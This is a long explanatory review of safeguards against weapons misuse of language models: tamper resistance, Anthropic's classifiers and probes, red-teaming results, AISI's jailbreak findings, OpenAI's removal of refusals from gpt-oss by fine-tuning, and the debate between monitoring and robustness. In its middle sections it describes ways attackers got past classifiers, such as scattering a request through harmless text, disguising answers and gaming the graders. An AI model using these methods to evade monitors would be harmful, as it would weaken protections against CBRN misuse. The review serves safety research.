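$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing $Z$, and $H(Y\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose the answer is equally likely to be yes or no, which is one bit of uncertainty. If $Z$ always matches the answer, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is one bit. If $Z$ matches 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits remain and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. If $Z$ is the same whatever the answer is, the mutual information is zero.

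Rosati and colleagues consider two measures of the hazardous information in a model. The first is the information that the weights contain about a particular collection of hazardous documents. A perfect filter makes this zero, since the model never trained on those documents, but the measure leaves out anything learned from safe documents that helps with the hazardous subject. The second, which is closer to the aim of unlearning, is the information that the model's internal representation gives about the correct answers. They show that both can be zero in a model that recovers its hazardous capability at once.

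#### A model with one parameter

In their example, the model has a single parameter, $a$. The input $x$ is either 1 or −1 with equal probability, the correct answer $y$ equals $x$, and the model outputs $ax$. The developer releases it with $a=0$. The output is then 0 for both inputs, so it gives no information about the answer, and the mutual information between the two is zero.

The attacker fine-tunes the model on correct examples. For either input, the loss is half the squared error:

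$$L(a)=\tfrac12(ax-y)^2=\tfrac12(a-1)^2$$

At $a=0$ the loss is 0.5 and its slope is $a-1=-1$. A training step subtracts the slope times the step size from the parameter. With a step size of 1, the new value is $0-1\times(-1)=1$. The model now outputs 1 for 1 and −1 for −1, so it has recovered in one step, with zero loss. With a step size of 0.1, each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, and ten steps lower the loss from 0.5 to about 0.06.

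Zero mutual information can't guarantee resistance for more than one step, because this model has zero mutual information and recovers in one step. Recovery is this easy because the model's input already contained the answer and it only had to start using it. A filtered language model may have a milder form of this weakness, since it still reads English well and knows ordinary biology.

A second example has two parameters and outputs $abx$. The output is always 0 if $a=0$ and $b=1$, or if both are 0, so a user could not tell these two models apart. But one training step of size 1 fixes the first model completely, while the second never improves because changing either parameter alone has no effect on its output. How fast a model learns therefore depends on its weights as well as its behavior.

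The order of the training data can matter in the same way. Rosati and colleagues prove, again for a very simple model, that a hazardous example seen early in training can leave as much information in the weights as one seen late, but take longer to recover. In experiments, a language model with 160 million parameters generally recovered the target material faster when that material had appeared later in training.

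#### The test on the Deep Ignorance models

Many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. Rosati and colleagues took the unfiltered and strongly filtered models, made a copy of each with different but equivalent weights, and fine-tuned all four on WMDP biology questions. Making the copies takes no extra data or training, and before fine-tuning they give the same answers as the released models. The researchers chose weights that make the filtered model learn faster and the unfiltered model learn more slowly. The table shows percentage accuracy after 293 updates, averaged over three runs, on the questions used for training and on 100 others.

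| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Unfiltered, slower equivalent | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, faster equivalent | 69.3 | 54.0 |

With its original weights, the filtered model scored about ten points below the unfiltered model on the training questions. After the rewriting it caught up, scoring 69.3% to the unfiltered model's 68.9%. On the held-out questions, the slower version of the unfiltered model did worse than the original filtered model. The researchers also rewrote the weights of a small model from which they had tried to remove a subject after training. In a single run, this reduced the number of steps the model needed to recover the subject from 280 to 25.

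Rosati and colleagues' results don't support the claim in their introduction that the original tamper-resistance results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model". Accuracy on the training questions partly measures memorization, so the held-out questions are a better test of knowledge. On those, the rewriting closed about 60% of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models, leaving six points. They also didn't report a faster version of the unfiltered model. An attacker could presumably speed that one up too, and it might then regain its lead.

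The test was also small. It covered one pair of models, three runs that differed only in the order of the training questions, and one set of 100 held-out questions, so six points is six questions. The attack used 293 updates on the benchmark's own questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers for 10,000 steps. Multiple-choice practice can teach a model to exploit badly written options. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP biology, and one strong model reached 54.7% without seeing the questions. Part of the filtered model's rise to 54.0% may therefore come from exploiting the options rather than learning biology.

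The mathematical point holds despite these objections, because one counterexample is enough to prove it. A developer can't certify a model as tamper-resistant by showing that it contains no information about the hazardous data, and a test that uses only the weights as released may overstate how difficult an attack is. The same concern could apply to the 20-fold gain from suppression, because it is also a measure of learning speed. Rosati and colleagues are more measured in their discussion than in their introduction, describing the result as a limit on certification and accepting that filtering and unlearning may still slow attackers down.

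The result also does little to weaken O'Brien and colleagues' argument about data. Rewriting the weights can make a model learn faster, but it adds no facts, and the attacker in this experiment had more than a thousand expert-written questions and answers. O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. A fair test would give the filtered and unfiltered models the equivalent weights that learn fastest, fine-tune both on papers for thousands of steps, and score them on the cloze questions.

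## Safeguards that AI companies have deployed against weapons-related misuse

A company that runs a model on its own computers can protect it without changing the model, by using separate software to read each conversation and stop the ones that seem to be about weapons. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described its version, called Constitutional Classifiers, in two papers. Developers of open-weight models can't depend on such software.

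### When a model needs stronger protection

Anthropic and OpenAI both have policies that call for stronger safeguards on more capable models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASL). Until May 2025 all its models were at ASL-2, which meant training them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and guarding the weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 protections are meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers.

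Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections without having determined whether the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that a model had to move to a higher safety level if it reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet established that it was far enough below one. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2, according to the models' system card. Anthropic had prepared the ASL-3 protections in advance, and the report says that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them but that models due soon might.

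OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, reports that the company treated ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI also screens conversations in two stages. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a fast classifier first decides whether the content concerns biology, and if it does, a second check that uses more compute follows.

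### How Constitutional Classifiers work

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. They reason that a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of limited use to a novice trying to make a weapon, who needs help with many steps and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

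The developer first writes a "constitution", a plain-English list of the kinds of content to block and the kinds to allow. In chemistry, for example, the system should block help with obtaining restricted chemicals and allow explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers for every category. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them using known jailbreak techniques. Another model generates new attacks, including long and multi-turn ones.

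Training a classifier to block harmful requests is similar to adversarial training, but the attacks are examples written beforehand instead of the results of a new search at each step. Because the classifier is a separate model, training it can't damage the chatbot's own abilities. However, the classifier requires extra computation and blocks some harmless requests by mistake.

Two classifiers then monitor the conversation. The input classifier checks the user's messages. It is also trained to block attempts to agree on a code with the chatbot, because the output classifier checks only the answer and might miss a coded one.

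The output classifier gives a new score after every token, so that it can cut off an answer partway through. This makes training awkward, because the label $y$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) applies to the answer as a whole. Let $s_t$ be the classifier's estimate, after $t$ tokens, of the probability that the full answer is harmful. For an answer of $T$ tokens, Sharma and colleagues minimize

$$L=\lambda L_{\text{next}}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{BCE}(y,\,p_t),\qquad p_t=(1-\omega)\,s_t+\omega\max_{k\le t}s_k$$

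$\text{BCE}$, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the prediction $p_t$ moves away from the label. $L_{\text{next}}$ is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which keeps training stable, and $\lambda$ is its weight. The number $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

If the scores after three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the prediction after the third token is 0.2 at the start of training. Halfway through the change, when $\omega=0.5$, it is $(0.2+0.7)/2=0.45$, and at the end it is 0.7, the highest score so far. The final version matches how the system works in use, because once a high score has stopped an answer, a later low score can't restart it. Sharma and colleagues don't start with this version because it sends a learning signal only through the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable.

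### What the red teamers found

To test a prototype safeguard, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and gave them ten harmful CBRN questions. A language model graded the answers against a list of points that an unprotected model would typically cover, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as well as the unprotected model's. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

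None of the 113 reports that participants submitted contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six at the half-detail standard. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report contained answers to more than five, and no participant got answers to more than six across all of their reports. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the result came from a software error that kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

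The most successful participants mostly exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to mention many of the points on the grading list. Sharma and colleagues therefore think many high-scoring answers would be less useful than one would expect from their scores. They acknowledge that the grading had trouble separating harmless knowledge from information that would really help, so scores could have been too high or too low.

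Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected to the goal of finding a jailbreak that worked on all the questions. He thought one that worked on only some of them would still have shown worrying gaps (Willison, 2025). Anthropic kept the same kind of goal, with eight questions, for a public test that ran from February 3 to 10, 2025 (The Decoder, 2025).

Sharma and colleagues defend the goal with a simple model in which making a weapon takes many steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. If ten steps all needed detailed answers, the attacker would get all ten only $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, of the time. The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, but a real attacker could try a different jailbreak on each step that failed, or find the missing step in a textbook. Sharma and colleagues call the model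 illustrative. It supports the claim that partial jailbreaks are less dangerous, but it is weaker support for any particular number.

The prototype's more serious problem was that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Refusing that many requests made it impractical as a product, and also made it easier to defend against attackers.

### The version fit for use

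Accounts of the red teaming often cite a low refusal rate that was measured on a later version of the system. Sharma and colleagues built that version by fine-tuning the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a longer list of allowed content and more varied training data. It covered only chemical weapons. It blocked more than 95% of 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training data, compared with 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ordinary refusal training. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, though the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

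When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the broader CBRN constitution, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. The paid red teamers did not test either improved version. The paper therefore shows that a very strict classifier can resist skilled people for thousands of hours and that a usable one can stop a large set of automated attacks, but not whether a usable one can resist skilled people.

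### Watching the whole exchange

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, took up that question a year later. They first attacked the existing system, which paired an input classifier with an output classifier, and found two main weaknesses. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through harmless text and had the model put them together. Others had the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier, which couldn't see the question, classified it as harmless.

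These attacks made the model less useful to the attacker. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% without an attack, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues worry that attackers could find a disguise that weakens the model less.

To fix this, they built an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the question. This increased the compute needed for protection by about 50%, so they added a lighter classifier that screens all traffic first and passes on only what looks suspicious, about 10%. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because a flagged exchange gets a second check rather than a refusal.

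#### Probes on the model's activations

The last step was to replace the lightweight classifier with a linear probe, a kind of monitoring that Zou and colleagues had tried alongside circuit breakers. The probe reads internal activations that the chatbot already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

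At each token, the probe multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds up the products to get a score that is positive if the text looks harmful and negative if it looks harmless. Cunningham and colleagues changed the usual way of training such a probe by averaging the score over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't stop an answer. If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the average is about −1.4, and the text still counts as harmless.

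They also weight the loss toward the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. With $\bar z_t$ as the averaged score, the weight on token $t$ is

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{\bar z_k/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. With $\tau=1$ and three averaged scores of −3, 0 and 3, the weights are about 0.2%, 4.7% and 95%. A harmful conversation usually opens with harmless text, and ordinary training would penalize the probe for judging that opening correctly. Here the opening barely counts. In a harmless conversation, the same formula makes any confident false alarm expensive.

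Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges saved from earlier red teaming, in which nobody had aimed attacks at the probe. It did better than the low-compute classifier it was to replace and almost matched one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe tended to make different mistakes.

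In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a Haiku 4.5 classifier, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of their scores. Red teamers then attacked this system for an estimated 1,736 hours. The table compares four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

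| System | Running cost, compared with the first | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the best-supported result. The paper's headline 40-fold reduction is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four systems. Relative to the first system, the reduction is about 29-fold. The paper also compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported by Sharma and colleagues, but Anthropic's first system in the table already had a rate of 0.073%. The final system refuses slightly more often than the two before it.

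The evidence on robustness is weaker because it depends on very few successful attacks. If the final system had been as vulnerable per query as the first, red teamers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests. Still, nobody in the program found a way to get all eight answers from the final system, whereas four attacks had done so against the first, after an average of 27 hours of work. The two-stage system also passed this test, but experts outside the program later found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools.

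### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests companies' safeguards and works with the companies to improve them. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It also reported that the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025.

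The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time needed to jailbreak models rose from minutes to several hours "between model generations". The figure compares only two systems on one category of request, so it does not establish a steady trend. Xander Davies of AISI said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his team took about five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse and about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model for other kinds of harm. He attributed the improvement to companies' effort and investment, not to more capable models. *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, from the news outlet Transformer, quotes a similar explanation from the institute for why robustness varies so much between companies.

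Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers were more robust than smaller ones trained on the same data, so capability helps a company that has decided to build a classifier. Davies's comparison shows that a strong model isn't enough when a company hasn't made that effort.

AISI also developed an automated attack and tested it on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks against both that also worked on harmful questions it had not used in the search. Nasr and colleagues had reached the same result with adaptive attacks on academic defenses, but AISI's targets were two of the strongest safeguards in public use.

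Several hours is still short compared with the months that someone might spend planning a biological attack. A novice may need far longer than AISI's specialists to find a jailbreak, but an expert can find one and share it, and a universal jailbreak is easy to reuse until the company patches it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that current safeguards against biological and chemical misuse "can be consistently circumvented". In response, they added a new priority, preparing society for misuse that safeguards fail to prevent.

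### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open-weight model

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI estimated what people could do with it after removing its safeguards. Wallace and colleagues did this by taking the role of an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

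For the 2025 paper "Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs", OpenAI researchers first trained the company's open-weight model gpt-oss to stop refusing requests. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and its general ability stayed intact. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in cybersecurity, with access to a computer terminal. They compared the resulting models with OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company had rated below the "High" capability level of its Preparedness Framework in both fields.

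On OpenAI's biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, the model did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than the open-weight Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It beat the human expert score on a set of long written questions, which the released version had refused to answer, but it did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

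Fine-tuning hardly helped in cybersecurity. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from poor planning and clumsy tool use. No model succeeded without hints in simulated networks that required a chain of attacks.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available in open models without substantially advancing them, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated those models and overstated how much gpt-oss adds. They may also have underestimated gpt-oss itself, because their training data was limited, their tools were basic, and they did not put back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

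Wallace and colleagues point out a weakness in their own comparison with existing models. If every developer measures its model against the best one already available, each release can seem to add little risk while the series as a whole reaches a dangerous level. They recommend considering absolute risk as well, and expect that even small open models could eventually reach High capability.

The study also raised doubts about one form of data filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss, but not for its hosted model o4-mini. Once Wallace and colleagues had removed the refusals from both models, the two did about equally well on biology. This is consistent with the results of O'Brien and colleagues, who removed every document that their filter flagged, because a model that sees half the papers on a subject can still learn it. For open biological models,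 AISI found that filtering was effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

### Measuring what refusals hide

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives other developers a cheaper way to run this kind of check. It defines the safety gap as the difference in a model's effective dangerous capability before and after someone removes its safeguards. It estimates that capability by multiplying accuracy on WMDP by the share of dangerous requests the model complies with.

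For example, a model that gets 70% on WMDP and complies with 5% of dangerous requests scores 0.035. If fine-tuning raises its compliance to 95%, it scores 0.665, so the gap is 0.63. However, a model with no relevant knowledge still gets 25% on WMDP by guessing, so it scores 0.25 if it complies with everything. The gap can therefore make a small model with little relevant knowledge look more dangerous than it is.

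The designers tested Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They removed the safeguards by fine-tuning and by abliteration, the editing method that Kuo and colleagues later used. The gap between models with and without safeguards widened as the models grew, probably because larger models know more, so removing their refusal training exposes more. None of these models had any tamper resistance, but the result does show that the consequences of safeguard failure are worse for larger models.

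### What developers of open-weight models report

OpenAI's tampering test of gpt-oss appears to be an exception. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the technical reports for ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models from 2025, each from a different organization. Only the gpt-oss documentation covered tests of what happens after tampering. The other families included Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4. Six of the ten reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, though some of them were referring to later stages of training, not pretraining.

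Casper and colleagues stress that "no mention" doesn't mean a developer did nothing. A company may test privately, or decide that publishing its tests would help attackers. But outsiders can't check unpublished tests, and caution is hard to accept as a reason for withholding results when OpenAI published its own without releasing the fine-tuned model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* gives a similar account of earlier practice. Meta reported that it had evaluated its Llama models for CBRN risks, without giving its methods or results. Alibaba reported brief safety tests of Qwen-2.5 on subjects such as fraud and privacy, apparently with the safeguards in place, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for its models.

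Casper and colleagues think private companies have little incentive to develop better tamper-resistant safeguards, because the research is a risky investment and any safeguard will resist only so much tampering. They estimated that open models were only 6 to 12 months behind the best hosted ones. A capability that leads a company to put classifiers around its hosted model could therefore soon be available in an open model that has none.

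### Research methods with no record of use

None of the ten technical reports mentions training a model to resist tampering. Anthropic's two papers on classifiers and OpenAI's gpt-oss study don't report using unlearning, circuit breakers or tamper-resistant training. None of these works documents a frontier model that relies on any of the three methods. Gray Swan used circuit breakers in Cygnet, but that model was a version of Llama-3 with eight billion parameters. Some companies may use these methods without having said so.

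Sharma and colleagues explain why Anthropic chose classifiers instead. They write that unlearning often fails to erase knowledge fully, and that it is unclear whether methods that act on a model's internals could match classifiers on their own. A classifier also requires no change to the chatbot's training, and the company can update it by rewriting the constitution. Wallace and colleagues, who could not rely on classifiers to protect an open model, cite TAR and self-destructing models as examples of methods that developers will probably need in future.

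Companies draw most directly on robustness research when they train their systems on invented attacks and pay people to try to break the whole system before relying on it. Cunningham and colleagues cite the 2019 guidance by Carlini, Mądry and others on testing defenses against adversaries. Sharma and colleagues cite the 2021 agenda of Hendrycks and colleagues, but in discussing monitoring that could spot new jailbreaks. The classifiers come at least as much from content moderation, where companies were already using them to find abusive text. Anthropic's probe is the part of these systems most similar to a circuit breaker.

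## Whether this work vindicates the ML safety program

The ML safety program made some good predictions. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues warned that people might misuse AI for weapons research and suggested teaching models to forget dangerous abilities, and within three years Hendrycks was helping to do just that. But a good prediction is only part of what someone might mean by saying that later events vindicated the program. Full vindication would need four claims to be true:

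- Somebody could cause a catastrophe with help from an AI model.
- Preventing this requires models, or safeguards around them, that withstand deliberate attack.
- The research that the program promoted produced the defenses that developers came to use.
- Those defenses arrived sooner because of the program.

Misuse could be a serious danger without robustness being essential, since companies might manage it with identity checks and reports to the police. Even if robustness is essential, the research on it might have happened without the program.

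### Whether AI help could lead to a catastrophe

The agenda papers argued in general terms that AI misuse is dangerous. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that people commonly turn high-impact technologies into weapons, and that a destructive use of AI could lead to other existential risks. As an early sign, they cited drug-discovery software that had advanced the design of chemical weapons.

Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (2024), written mostly by Ryan Greenblatt with contributions from Buck Shlegeris, gives a more specific scenario for language models. In it, a small group wants to carry out a biological attack but has no leading experts and would get stuck on its own. A model could get the group unstuck by giving many hours of the kind of advice that human experts would refuse to give.

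*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help beginners with such work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was of a type used in gene therapy. Participants got safety training but no protocols, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

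The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

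The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. The difference in cell growing was close to the usual threshold for significance among all participants (P = 0.059) and passed it among regular attenders (P = 0.025). People with language models also finished that task about six days earlier.

So few people completed the core tasks that Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. Under the model, the true value has a 95% probability of lying between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), so the data are consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to more than doubling the chance of success. Their estimate for completing the core sequence was 1.32. They also divided four of the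 tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with language models than of the other group got as far as each step in 21 cases.

The trial was too small given how few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language model group to finish the core sequence, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its main result is therefore poor evidence that language models make no difference, though it is decent evidence against the very large effects that forecasters expected.

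It also shows that benchmark scores can be a poor guide to practical help. The participants could use OpenAI's o3, which had outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Yet in the DNA task the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Over the weeks, people with access to the models came to see them as less helpful, while people without access became more convinced that they were missing out. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

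The trial provides limited evidence about real attackers. Hong and colleagues made the work easier than a real project by supplying the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and by testing the tasks separately. But the models may have looked less useful than they could be because participants got only four hours of training in how to use them and couldn't study outside the sessions. The models had no safety classifiers, so answers blocked by classifiers can't explain the weak effect. The newest model in the trial dates from August 2025, and Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk.

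One success could be enough for a catastrophe, so an average over beginners also isn't quite the right measure. If 100 groups each had a 1% chance of succeeding, we would expect one success, and a 1.4-fold improvement would raise that to 1.4. The same improvement would hardly matter if only one group were trying. Five people in the internet group finished the core sequence in eight weeks without AI, so a motivated person with a good laboratory may need less help than the scenario assumes.

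Companies have been more cautious than this evidence alone would require. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections as a precaution. Such decisions are weak evidence about uplift, because a company can take precautions without showing that the danger is real.

Hong and colleagues did not study hacking, where the danger is different. Greenblatt and Shlegeris point out that thousands of people already hack for a living, so unless a model is far better than they are, it adds harm mainly by making their work cheaper, which takes a great many requests. They guess that a company might keep damage under $100 million just by letting no more than 100,000 criminal requests through, whereas in biology a few hundred might be too many.

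The claim that misuse could be catastrophic is credible, but public evidence doesn't establish it. Models from mid-2025 probably had a modest effect for beginners doing biology. The trial can't show how large the effect would be with later models or for people who already have some training.

### Robust models or good monitoring

In December 2023 Aidan O'Gara, an AI safety researcher, argued that work on adversarial robustness could help prevent catastrophic misuse. Researchers at the time mostly justified such work as a way to supervise advanced AI. O'Gara argued that a model able to cause harm should reliably refuse to, but that the leading chatbots still complied under attack. He saw little hope of an easy fix in a decade of research on image classifiers. The best image models still failed on about three in ten small photographs, even when the attacker could make only limited changes.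 He thought progress was possible if researchers considered a wider range of attacks and tested their defenses better.

O'Gara assumed that hosted models would be more dangerous than open ones and that attackers could query them. He wanted robustness as one layer of protection, alongside unlearning, legal liability and better defenses against disease.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris wrote their essay in reply. They agreed that misuse might be catastrophic and that robustness was hard, but they thought a company could manage without much more of it than GPT-4 and Claude 2 already had. Their plan for biology has these parts:

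1. Leave biology, particularly virology and synthetic biology, out of the main model's training data.
2. Offer a second model, trained on that data, to customers who prove their identity, for example with a passport, and pay perhaps five times as much.
3. Have several different AI monitors check each exchange. Some see only the question or only the answer, and others see text with random parts left out or reworded.
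4. Have human experts read the most suspicious exchanges.
5. Ban anyone who attempts misuse or a jailbreak, and report suspected terrorism to the FBI.

The plan depends on catching a person once instead of blocking every attempt. A jailbreak that gets an answer still fails if a human reads the exchange afterwards and calls the police. Suppose that an attacker needs $n$ answers and the company catches each attempt with probability $p$. If the attempts are independent, the chance of catching the attacker before the end is

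$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Greenblatt and Shlegeris take $p=5\%$ and $n=100$, which gives 99.4%, and they assume that humans can review only the most suspicious 0.1% of exchanges. The result changes quickly with other numbers:

| Answers the attacker needs | Monitors catch 1% of attempts | Monitors catch 5% | Monitors catch 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% | 89.3% |
| 30 | 26.0% | 78.5% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

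Weak monitors are good enough if an attacker needs a hundred answers. If the attacker needs only ten, monitors that catch one attempt in five let through about one attacker in ten. Greenblatt and Shlegeris acknowledge that a few very good answers might be enough, and they call this a possible crux, a point that might decide the disagreement. They think a model probably couldn't answer a very broad question about weapons well in a single reply. Hong and colleagues' trial gives their assumption some support, since participants sent the models about 23 prompts a day on average and most still didn't complete the core sequence.

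The independence assumption is weaker, because a disguise that fools every monitor once will probably fool them again. An attacker who has found one may therefore face little risk from the next ninety-nine requests. Greenblatt and Shlegeris assume attackers cannot find one safely, because each failed experiment risks a ban. Attackers might still practice on a copy of the system built from open models, so the plan includes red teams that try this.

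Published tests do not settle whether the plan would work. The people who got past Anthropic's classifiers used long or automated searches, which attackers can't run if they lose their account after the first detected attempt. The tests show that the monitors alone can be beaten, but not how many people would get through if each failure had consequences.

The number of attackers also matters. If each has a 0.6% chance of escaping detection, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of 200 gets through. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest a rule requiring the company to close the service or make its monitoring considerably more reliable if more than three FBI investigations are open at once.

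O'Gara replied that the plan still depends on automated monitors, and that less robust monitors make it more expensive. Having a person check one user's 300 messages a month, at 15 seconds each, costs $6.25 in wages at $5 an hour and $18.75 at $15 an hour, out of a $20 subscription. A filter that reliably clears 99% of messages would cut this by 99%, but relying on it is unsafe if an attacker can beat it. Greenblatt answered that a company only needs its monitors to rank misuse above most other traffic, not to catch every case.

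By the end of this exchange the two sides were fairly close. O'Gara accepted that simple monitoring might be cheap and effective against the attacks then known, and Greenblatt and Shlegeris wrote that better robustness would "still help considerably". They disagreed about whether robustness was necessary or only useful.

Their plan also fits the older program better than it first appears. Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed anomaly detection to catch weapons research. They wanted detectors with few false alarms, so that operators wouldn't start ignoring them, and warned that attackers might use machine learning to evade detection. If Greenblatt and Shlegeris are right, the agenda paper was right about misuse, but its most important part is monitoring, not adversarial robustness.

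Neither monitoring nor identity checks protect an open-weight model. Greenblatt and Shlegeris make this point and argue that developers shouldn't release a model that substantially lowers the barrier to biological weapons until society has strong enough defenses. A developer that does release such a model needs a safeguard that survives tampering. Filtering the pretraining data is the most promising one so far, but it is hard to describe as robustness research in the usual sense.

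On the evidence so far, preventing catastrophic misuse of a hosted model requires some robustness, mostly in the monitors, but less if attackers need many answers and get few chances. The need for tamper resistance is much clearer for open-weight models, but research hasn't met it.

### The objection from misaligned AI

Some researchers who worry about AI catastrophe think misuse is the wrong target. They worry mainly about misaligned AI, which would pursue goals its developers did not intend and might take control from people. A classifier that blocks questions about pathogens does not change such a system's goals.

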